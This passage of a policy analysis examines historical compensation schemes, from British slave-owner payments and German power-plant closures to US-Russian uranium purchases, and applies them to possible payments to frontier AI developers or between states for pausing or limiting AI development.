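Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, but slavery remained legal in its colonies. When parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, owners there held about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. The government first offered the owners a loan of £15 million. Plantation owners and merchants, who had members in both houses of parliament, objected, and the government replaced the loan with a grant of £20 million, about 40 per cent of its yearly spending.

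Officials based the payment for each enslaved person on average sale prices in each colony in the eight years to 1830, so owners could not increase their claims by bidding up prices once abolition looked likely. The payments came to about 44 per cent of the £45 million at which officials valued the enslaved people.

Historians at University College London have traced about 46,000 claims. Around 3,000 claimants lived in Britain, and they received about half of the money. Some owners held hundreds of people and others only one or two. The enslaved people received nothing, and the Act required most of them to keep working for their former owners without wages for up to 45 hours a week, which gave the owners part of their compensation in forced labour. This system, which the Act called apprenticeship, was due to last up to six years, but the colonies ended it in 1838 after protests.

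The money helped the Act through parliament and gave the owners' allies a reason to accept it. It also gave colonial assemblies a reason to cooperate, because owners could collect only after their colony's assembly had passed a satisfactory law. Slavery ended in law on 1 August 1834.

It is much less certain that abolition needed the payment. Enslaved people in Jamaica had staged a large uprising at the end of 1831, hundreds of thousands of Britons had signed petitions against slavery, and the planters had lost seats in the electoral reform of 1832. Parliament might soon have abolished slavery without paying, or it might have taken several more years, with 800,000 people still enslaved. The state borrowed most of the money, and the British Treasury said in 2018 that taxpayers had finished paying off the debt only in 2015.

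The money, like the town's offer to the paint factory, went to those who could obstruct the change. Those who had suffered most had no vote in parliament and no power over the terms.

### Whether the owners deserve it

Paying owners to stop polluting conflicts with a principle of environmental law, the *polluter-pays principle*, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1972. Under this principle, polluters should bear the cost of the measures that governments require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. By that standard, the paint factory's owner should bear the loss from closing instead of making a profit on it. From 1974 the OECD accepted limited public aid during a transition, so even its version allows exceptions.

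American courts have sometimes followed similar reasoning. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas shut its breweries without compensation, because a state could stop activities "injurious to the health, morals, or safety of the community", as Miceli and Segerson recount. But a harm and a lost benefit can be two descriptions of the same thing. A landowner who drains a marsh could be described as harming the neighbours or merely as ceasing to provide them with a free flood defence. Under a solution proposed by the economist William Fischel, which Miceli and Segerson report, the government owes compensation if it demands more of owners than people can normally expect, such as leaving land empty for others to enjoy, but not if it only makes them behave as well as everyone else.

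What the owners could have known about the harm seems a better guide to whether they deserve payment than the fact that they broke no law, which defenders of payment often cite. Most boat owners and power companies broke no law, but neither did slave owners, whose claim existed only because the law had turned people into property. Someone who built a CFC factory in 1970, four years before scientists warned about the ozone layer, has a stronger claim than someone who built one in 1990. A cut-off date that excludes the second factory is fairer and also reduces the incentive to build.

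The recipient of the money may also not be the one who made the investment or the profit. In 2016 Vattenfall sold its eastern German lignite business, now LEAG, to a Czech group and left about €1.7 billion in cash in the business because the buyers were taking on large liabilities, such as restoring the mines. Buyers who pay less for a business because it may have to close have already been compensated for that risk, so if the government later pays them for the closure, they may be paid twice for part of the loss.

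The most practical reply is that refusing to pay also harms people, because the activity may continue for longer. Suppose an activity does €50 million of damage a year, and a payment of €60 million would end it two years sooner. Paying would spare the public €100 million of damage. The public would have to decide whether denying the owners an undeserved payment is worth giving up the €40 million difference. Michael Trebilcock, a law professor in Toronto, argues in *Dealing with Losers* (2014) that governments which ignore the losers from a reform often fail to get the reform at all. On this view, payment should be compared with continued harm, since a ban without payment may not be achievable. Kaplow also accepts that relief can buy off opposition to a reform. But the argument depends entirely on how much delay the payment avoids, which the owners have reason to exaggerate.

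Governments can also pay workers rather than owners. In addition to the payments to RWE and LEAG, Germany gives coal workers aged 58 and over an allowance for up to five years until they can draw a pension. Workers have usually earned much less from the activity than its owners, and cannot spread the risk of losing a job across many investments. Paying them can also weaken an owner's political position, because a threat to jobs is often a company's best argument against closure, but it does not remove an owner's legal veto.

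Payments to workers are easier to take away than those to slave owners, who received their money within a few years of abolition. Since 1962 the United States has offered income support and retraining to people who lose their jobs to imports, but the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed it.

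## What paying frontier AI developers could look like

German power companies went to court over the closure of their reactors, and slave owners used their seats in parliament to oppose abolition. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time, are in a more unusual position because several have asked for limits on their own industry. One has to know whether they would lose anything from such limits before asking what they should receive.

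### Who would lose from a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also say they support a slowdown, though they disagree about how to get one, according to the NPR report *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, published by WKAR. In December Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. He also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases.

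Smaller companies object. David Bellamy, a researcher at the United Arab Emirates-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing capacity, capital and customers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

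Which developer would want payment depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both have to stop training, the gap stays, and the follower would want payment for losing its chance to catch up. If the rule instead sets a ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower reaches it in about six months, and the leader would want payment for losing its advantage.

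Chipmakers would also lose sales, and subscribers would wait longer for better models.

### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose a pause postponed all of a company's future profits by *T* years and changed nothing else. If the company is worth *V* today and its investors expect a return of *r* a year, its value would fall to *Ve*<sup>−*rT*</sup>, so its owners would lose

*V*(1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>)

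OpenAI raised $15 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. At a return of 10 per cent, a dollar that arrives a year late is worth about 90 cents, and a one-year pause costs OpenAI's owners $119 billion. (The company had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make the loss $133 billion.)

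| Loss to OpenAI's owners ($ billion) | Return of 10% | Return of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day pause | 30 | 60 |
| One-year pause | 119 | 227 |
| Two-year pause | 227 | 412 |

The 90-day row overstates the cost of Amodei's pause, because a company could go on selling its new model in the meantime.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* values the company at $1.8 trillion at the close, counting every share that staff and others may still claim. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same closing price, presumably without those shares. A year's delay would cost $171 billion at the higher valuation and $124 billion at the lower. The share price fell 13 per cent on the first day, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, which is more than the 9.5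 per cent the formula deducts for a year's pause.

The formula's largest omission is competition. It assumes that a company resumes its growth where it left off after a pause, and few companies have as much growth to lose as frontier AI developers. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. If OpenAI paused alone for a year and rivals permanently took a quarter of its future business, its owners would lose about $400 billion instead of $119 billion. That may be why the leading companies ask for a slowdown that covers everybody.

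Existing contracts also add to the loss. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing infrastructure. An earlier draft of its prospectus reportedly listed commitments of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Even on the older figure, Anthropic would owe around $41 billion a year, whether or not it could use all the capacity.

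Other omissions make the formula's figure too high. A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, and it saves some of its research spending. Investors who bought shares in November 2026 had also heard two months of calls for a slowdown from the industry's leaders, so the price they paid probably already allows for one.

Germany promised four nuclear companies and two lignite companies a total of about €6.8 billion. Under the formula, a one-year pause at OpenAI alone would cost roughly fifteen times as much. But an official who used Germany's later method for RWE, which relied on futures prices and counted at most three years of profit, might find no forgone profit at all. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку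 в $1,25 трлн*. Nearly all of its value lies in profits that investors expect years from now, and those have no futures market like the one for electricity.

### When American law requires payment

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Its effect depends on whether the government takes the property or only restricts what the owner does with it.

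If the government seizes something, it owes the owner the market value. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this covers movable goods, in a case about raisins that growers had to hand over under a federal marketing programme. A law that made developers surrender their chips would therefore almost certainly require payment, though the payment would normally exclude the profit the owner hoped to make with them.

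If a rule leaves the owner in possession, courts mostly apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court considered how much the refusal cost the owner, how far it upset the owner's investment expectations, and what kind of government action it was. The owner lost, mainly because it could still run the station at a reasonable return. The Court also cited older cases in which owners received no compensation even though a rule had cut the value of their land by 75 per cent or more.

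A cap on training would probably pass this test without payment. A loss of 9.5 per cent is small by those standards. Developers would struggle to show that they had expected unlimited training, since their own leaders have asked for limits and Anthropic reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. A general rule against a public danger is also more like the Kansas brewery ban of the 1880s than a seizure. Under a 1992 judgment, a rule that left land with no economic value would usually require payment, but the court also remarked that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation may make it worthless. No court has ruled on a training cap, so this is a prediction.

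A forced transfer of shares is much closer to a seizure. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would move 50 per cent of the shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company into a public fund. Better Than Random's newsletter essay *Wind of change* argues that the government would have to buy the shares at market value, for more than $1 trillion, and that the bill as written is most likely unconstitutional. At the November valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion. Supporters could try to recast the transfer as a tax, because ordinary taxes don't count as takings, but a tax payable only in one company's shares would invite the same lawsuit.

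The law therefore gives developers little leverage against a cap. Under the chemical plant formula, an owner who expects no court award should accept no less than (1 − *p*)*L*. For OpenAI's $119 billion, that is about $60 billion if the government has an even chance of imposing the cap and about $12 billion if the chance is 90 per cent.

### Five possible payments

Most of what follows is analogy. The fourth column shows what somebody has actually proposed.

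| Form | What the payment is for | Who would pay | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added costs | Moving staff and compute to safer work | Government | The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes incentives for the move |
| Payment for delay | Time without more capable models | Government | Analogy with German lignite |
| Buying chips or data centres | Removing the means of training | Government, or the owners of the remaining chips | Analogy with fishing; several plans restrict chips |
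| Levy on leaders | Followers' lost chance to catch up | Leading developers | Analogy with fishing |
| Terms other than cash | Accepting a slower pace | Taxpayers or customers | Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver; plans for public shareholdings have other aims |

### Moving staff and compute to safer work

Fist, Khan and colleagues set out the Institute for Progress's plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion. They are not sure that slowing down is worthwhile. If it becomes necessary, they want the government to define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, the government would begin "incentivizing AI companies to reallocate resources away from the most risky research" and towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Incentives could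 include grants, tax relief or penalties. A grant that covered the incremental cost of the move would most resemble the Multilateral Fund.

That cost could be lower than it sounds. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift compute away from *capabilities research*, the work of making models more powerful. In their illustration, a developer reduces the share of its compute used for this research from 64 to 19 per cent and increases the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on this research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

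Suppose that developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, and the shift moves $18 billion of it. About $13 billion worth of compute goes to customers, who pay for it, and about $5 billion worth goes to safeguards and to research that does not make models more powerful. The company's spending does not rise, and its income may rise this year. But it forgoes profit because its models improve more slowly than they would have. A fund that paid only added costs, as the Multilateral Fund usually does, would pay this company little or nothing, and the company might well refuse the deal.

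There is also disagreement about where compute for safety should come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers, under a regulator who limits how much service customers may lose. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In this model, the regulator should take compute only from customers if reaching the end of this period of rapid progress is valuable enough, and otherwise should take some from capabilities research too.

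In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk is lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the result is better evidence of how the two options compare than of how dangerous AI is. The choice between them matters for compensation because it determines who bears the loss. If the compute comes from capabilities research, shareholders bear most of it and can lobby against the restriction. Taking compute from customers instead leaves millions of subscribers with slower or scarcer service. Like the customers of the paint factory, they aren't party to the deal, so they can't ask to be paid for signing it.

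Grants for the move would have the same problem as the credits for destroying HFC-23. If the government pays for each unit of compute withdrawn from risky research, a developer can start more risky research first. A cut-off date would prevent that, but the grants would still pay the least cautious developers most, whereas Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid disadvantaging the more cautious companies. A developer with 64 per cent of its compute in capabilities research would be paid for a reduction of 45 percentage points, while one that had kept the share at 30 per cent would be paid for 11. Auditors would also have to decide which research counts as safety research, which is difficult because some of it makes models more capable too.

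### Paying for delay

A government could pay developers to stop training more capable models for a fixed time, much as Germany paid RWE to close power stations early. Nobody appears to have proposed this in any detail. The natural design would be to pay in quarterly instalments, as in the chemical plant example, and have auditors confirm that the company is keeping to the pause.

The first obstacle is that paying OpenAI and Anthropic for one year would cost about $290 billion, using OpenAI's latest valuation and Anthropic's higher one. Much of the money would also go to people whom few taxpayers would want to help. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Amodei and six co-founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic. They would therefore receive about $17 billion of a $171 billion payment to its owners. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia,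 which bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing, would receive some of the rest.

Paying only the leaders would achieve little. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for a year and Bellamy's institute kept its present pace, the institute would pass them after about six months. The government would have to restrict every developer that could catch up, including those it does not pay. Once it can do that, it can also restrict the leaders without their consent, which weakens the case for paying them. For now, the government won't impose a pause because President Trump opposes a slowdown, so it is unlikely to pay for one either.

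It is also unclear how much of the delay a payment would cause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei said "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, whatever the business pressure. If he keeps that promise, a government that paid Anthropic would be buying a pause it could have had for nothing, as Germany may have done with some of its hard-coal stations. The non-cancellable contracts make a payment more likely to affect the company's decision, because a company that owes billions for compute has a strong reason to use it. The Common Dreams article makes this point in arguing for postponing AI companies' listings until Congress has acted.

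A smaller payment is more likely to be worthwhile. If a law on pauses were already likely to pass, a modest sum could buy a promise not to sue and early cooperation with auditors, as the German contracts did.

### Buying chips and data centres

Authorities retired fishing boats because boats are easier to count than fish. Chips are likewise easier to count than algorithms, and the strictest plans for stopping AI development depend on controlling chips.

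The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to halt work on AI much more capable than humans, has published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. An annotated version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), would give states 120 days to locate every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a site open to international inspectors. Neither the paragraphs that order this move nor the clause that funds the new inspection agency through member states' contributions mentions paying the owners. Owners would therefore have to rely on national law for compensation.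 An American company that kept its chips and could still run approved models on them would face the *Penn Central* test and probably lose.

In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, another group of researchers proposes a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. As supplies of the new chips grew, owners would phase out the older ones. A government could speed up the phase-out by buying the older chips, though this extends the researchers' plan by analogy with fishing.

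Paying for the hardware would be manageable compared with paying for delay. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, so capacity equal to a million of them would cost about $31 billion. It would cost less for the government to swap chips that can train models for chips that can only run them, because it would have to cover only the difference in value. Customers would also keep their service.

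Buying only some of the chips would achieve much less than a partial buyout does in a fishery. Retiring a third of a fishing fleet lets the fish recover somewhat, but if a third of the chips were retired, the rest could still train the same models, only more slowly. The hardwired pause proposal estimates that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The buyer would therefore need nearly every large cluster and would face hold-outs unless it used compulsory purchase, paying market value under the Takings Clause.

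A voluntary scheme would also repeat the mistakes of New England's buyout. Owners would offer their oldest chips first and could spend the money on newer, faster ones, so a purchase without limits on chip production would mostly finance upgrades. Limits on production would make the remaining chips more valuable, and their owners could repay a government loan through a fee, as the Pacific trawler owners did.

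AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its computing capacity from partners such as Amazon and Google. If the government bought a partner's data centre, the partner would receive the money and Anthropic would lose the capacity. The government would have to settle with both, as it does when a fishing boat's owner and its permit holder are different people.

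### Leaders who pay laggards

On the Pacific coast, the owners who kept fishing paid those who left. An AI levy would work the same way. If a freeze protects the leaders from competition, they could pay the companies that lose the chance to catch up.

At its average pace for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $44 billion for the year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year. A 2 per cent levy on both companies' revenue would raise about $1.7 billion a year for companies such as Cohere. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably pass some of the levy on to customers, since customers would have fewer alternatives during a freeze.

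Any start-up could try to claim money from such a fund by describing itself as a frontier developer held back by the freeze, so the scheme would need a cut-off date and some measure of past activity, such as compute used for training before the freeze became public. Even then, it would be hard to say what a developer six months behind the leaders had lost, because without the freeze it might have caught up or run out of money.

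A law would have to impose the levy. If leading companies agreed among themselves to pay rivals to stop, they would probably break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from dividing a market. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a rival a large sum to keep a cheaper version of its medicine off the market. An AI company that paid Cohere not to train a better model would be doing something similar.

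Leaders will also accept the levy only if the freeze leaves them better off. They cannot lose $119 billion from a pause and also gain enough from it to pay their rivals, so a government should decide which it believes before designing either payment. A ceiling that lets followers catch up would make the levy unnecessary. A rule requiring leaders to license their existing models to rivals at a fair price would partly replace it, as when the Montreal Protocol's members promised developing countries access to substitutes.

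### Purchase guarantees, shares and antitrust permission

Governments can compensate companies with guarantees instead of cash. Germany's first nuclear phase-out gave the operators guaranteed volumes of electricity to generate. By analogy, a government could promise to buy a developer's unsold services during a pause. In the example of the developer that moves $13 billion worth of compute to customers, the government would pay nothing if customers bought all of it and would cover the shortfall if they didn't. The idea is politically sensitive because such a guarantee insures the company against having overestimated demand. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking for a federal "backstop" for its chip investments. She soon withdrew the remark, according to Better Than Random.

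Proposals for public shareholdings have attracted more attention, but they would move wealth from the companies to the public rather than pay companies to accept a restriction. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies voluntarily donate shares to a fund that would pay dividends to citizens, and in June President Trump said that the White House was discussing the idea with the company. Sanders's bill would compel the transfer and give the government votes and board seats. The nearest precedent for an exchange is the August 2025 deal in which the chipmaker Intel gave the government about 10 per cent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had not yet received.

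A government could instead buy new shares in a developer that agreed to pause. This would give the company cash for its contracts, but it would compensate the owners only if the government overpaid. Suppose a one-year pause cuts OpenAI's value from $1,250 billion to $1,131 billion, and the government puts in $119 billion, which brings the value back to $1,250 billion. If the government paid the share price from before the pause, it would get 8.7 per cent of the company, worth about $109 billion. The old owners would recover only about $10 billion of their loss. If it paid the fair price after the pause, they would recover nothing.

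A shareholding also changes the government's interests. A state that owns a tenth of a developer bears a tenth of the loss when it restricts the company, so it may hesitate to do so. But a government with board seats could press for a pause from inside the company, which would need no payment.

Permission to cooperate costs the treasury nothing, and it is the only one of these terms a developer has requested in connection with a slowdown. In a September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

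Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, mostly through public statements on the day the essay appeared, and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. They want to represent subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

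The plaintiffs would have to show that several chief executives agreeing in public amounts to an agreement under antitrust law, and that will be hard if the companies made no specific commitments to one another. The suit still makes a waiver more valuable, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their damages. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop such suits, so an effective waiver would need an act of Congress.

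Customers would bear the cost of a waiver. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily discuss prices too, and a broad exemption would give them far more than safety cooperation requires. Congress could limit the damage by listing the permitted subjects, requiring an official to attend and setting an end date for the exemption. It would still need to bind companies that decline to take part, since a waiver allows cooperation but doesn't require it.

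### Bailouts and windfalls

In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly campaign group, Sherer argues that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble. He urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue if it bursts. The Korea Times reports that in November 2026 investors were already questioning whether returns would justify the industry's spending, and that voters had just elected many Democrats sceptical of data centres. Sherer's warning also applies to a pause, because a developer with falling sales and non-cancellable contracts would welcome government payments to stop training, just as the owners of worn-out boats were the first to sell. LEAG's contract limits the risk of paying a failing business by ending payments for a unit's forgone profit after two unprofitable years in a row.

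*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), an Oxford University report that OpenAI helped to fund, proposes payments by AI companies rather than to them. Companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. The threshold is a yearly profit of around 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which today would be more than $1 trillion, with only nominal amounts due below it. A company would lose little by signing, because it would probably never earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to sign for that reason, and because the promise could improve relations with employees, customers and governments.

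The money could go to people who lose their jobs to AI. Unlike a payment for delay, which would compensate those who lose if AI development stops, the clause would compensate those who lose if it continues. O'Keefe and colleagues don't offer the clause as a way to slow AI development, and a company that signed it could still train any model it liked.

A government could still combine the two by paying a developer to pause on condition that it sign a windfall clause, although this too is an analogy that nobody seems to have proposed. If the developer later earned the enormous profits on which it had based its claim, it would return some of them to the public. If it never earned them, the public would have paid for a loss that did not occur. The government would therefore do better to keep the first payment small and promise more only if rivals outside the pause took the developer's business.

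## What payments between states over AI could look like

A developer that pauses may lose its business to a foreign rival that its own government cannot restrict. A lasting limit on AI therefore needs several states to agree, and some may want something in return.

The Multilateral Fund is an awkward model for payments over AI. Through the Fund, rich states paid poorer ones to forgo an old technology, but in AI the states with the most to give up are also the richest. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. These two are the main *compute-rich states*, meaning states that host or control a large share of the world's AI computing capacity.

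Other countries could hardly pay the United States or China in cash to restrain AI development. Compensating the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic for a one-year pause would cost about $290 billion, more than the roughly $212 billion that wealthy countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. Persuading the United States or China to hold back is therefore a different problem from persuading France, India or the United Arab Emirates not to build the same systems.

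### When the follower pays the leader

Suppose only two states can build the most advanced AI. Building it is worth 11 to the leader and 8 to the follower, in profits and military advantage. Each programme also causes an expected harm of 5 to each of the two states, through accidents and misuse.

| | Leader's result | Follower's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | 1 | −2 |
| Only the leader builds | 6 | −5 |
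| Only the follower builds | −5 | 3 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |

Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build. If they agreed to stop, the follower would gain 2 and the leader would lose 1. The leader would want at least 1 to agree and the follower would pay up to 2, so the money would go to the more advanced state.

If building were worth only 8 to the leader as well, both would gain from stopping and neither would have to pay. If it were worth 14, the leader would want at least 4 to stop, more than the follower would offer. Third countries that also face the harm could make up the difference, but each would prefer that the others pay.

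Payments work only if the governments believe in the danger. If they put the harm at 2 per programme instead of 5, building leaves the leader with 7 and the follower with 4, and neither has any reason to pay the other to stop.

### Reciprocal limits and shared test results

Under a reciprocal limit, each state accepts restrictions in return for the other doing the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, relies mainly on this exchange. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Some 2025 models already exceeded the upper limit, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

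Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede the American lead in AI, but they offer the United States no payment for it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-month lead may be worth little, or a great deal if AI systems soon speed up their own development. The American and Chinese governments could easily disagree about how much it is worth, and therefore about the price. They would at first be the only members of the council that governs the agreement.

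Either state can end its own restraint if the other cheats, but only if it finds out in time. Suppose a banned training run takes four months. If inspectors discover it after one month, the honest state can protest, impose sanctions or restart its own programme before the run finishes, but if they take four months to discover it, the cheater already has the model.

States could also give each other verified access to test results. Government bodies called AI safety institutes already test some companies' models before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that an institute may be able to run its most thorough tests only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) lists evaluation results among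 the information institutes could exchange to build trust and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

Such access is worth more to the follower than to the leader, because the leader has more to show. A government can stop sending results after a breach, but it can't take back what it has already sent. Governments also need to choose carefully which results to share. A finding that a model refuses to help with a weapon reveals little, but a description of how testers got it to help would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same.

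### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

A government has paid a rival to give up dangerous material before. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy uranium from Soviet warheads and use it as reactor fuel. In February 1993 the United States and Russia agreed on the sale of 500 tonnes over 20 years, for an expected $12 billion. At 25 kilograms per warhead, that was enough for 20,000 warheads.

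Russia diluted the uranium before shipping it, so it could not be used in weapons again without being re-enriched. Americans monitored the work at the Russian plants, and Russians could check that the fuel went to civilian use. American power companies ended up paying most of the cost because they needed fuel anyway. For two decades the programme supplied about a tenth of American electricity, and Russia reportedly earned about $17 billion from it.

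The agreement nearly broke down over the price. The United States privatised the company that bought the fuel. That company also sold its own fuel and had commercial reasons to limit Russian supplies. In 1998 Russia suspended deliveries in a dispute over payment for part of the uranium, and Congress provided $325 million to settle it. The last shipment arrived in December 2013.

The money reduced Russia's arsenal by fewer than 20,000 warheads, because Moscow had already decided to dismantle many of them. Russia also still held more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium when the programme ended. The purchase mainly removed material that thieves could have stolen and kept Russia's nuclear workers paid when the state had little money.

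Other states could buy the computing capacity that a training limit leaves idle, much as the United States bought uranium from Russia's dismantled warheads, and use it to run existing models for hospitals or schools. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a payment for restraint. At $2 an hour, a common rental price in 2025, renting a million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $17.5 billion a year, about as much as Russia earned from the uranium over 20 years. The buyers would get something useful for their money, and they could stop paying at any time.

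Unlike diluted uranium, a chip used to run models can later be used to train them. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop controls that owners cannot tamper with. Customers might also rent the chips anyway, so the capacity may not be idle.

### Civil nuclear help for renouncing weapons

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members that can help them develop it to do so. The five nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

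In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But many states had reasons besides the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, such as American protection, the cost of a weapons programme or fear of an attack. The United States persuaded South Korea to drop its weapons effort in the mid-1970s partly by threatening to block finance for its reactors, but it also threatened their alliance, which mattered more to a country facing North Korea.

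Civil nuclear help can also make weapons easier to build. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off further nuclear cooperation but couldn't take the reactor back. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that had received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that countries with power reactors attract more scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions.

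When the countries paying North Korea to freeze its plutonium plant stopped their deliveries, they limited their losses but did not bring it back into compliance. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze the plant in exchange for a promise of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. In 2002 the United States accused it of running a secret uranium programme, and the supplying countries stopped the oil deliveries. They never finished the reactors. North Korea restarted its plant and tested a bomb in 2006.

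### Sharing models, compute or revenue

*AI benefit sharing* means giving more countries access to what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes sharing resources such as compute from sharing access to AI systems and sharing financial proceeds. Most supporters want benefit sharing to promote development or fairness, while others see it as part of a bargain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares it to the Nagoya Protocol, which the paper describes in crude terms as a deal in which users pay countries for genetic resources such as wild plants.

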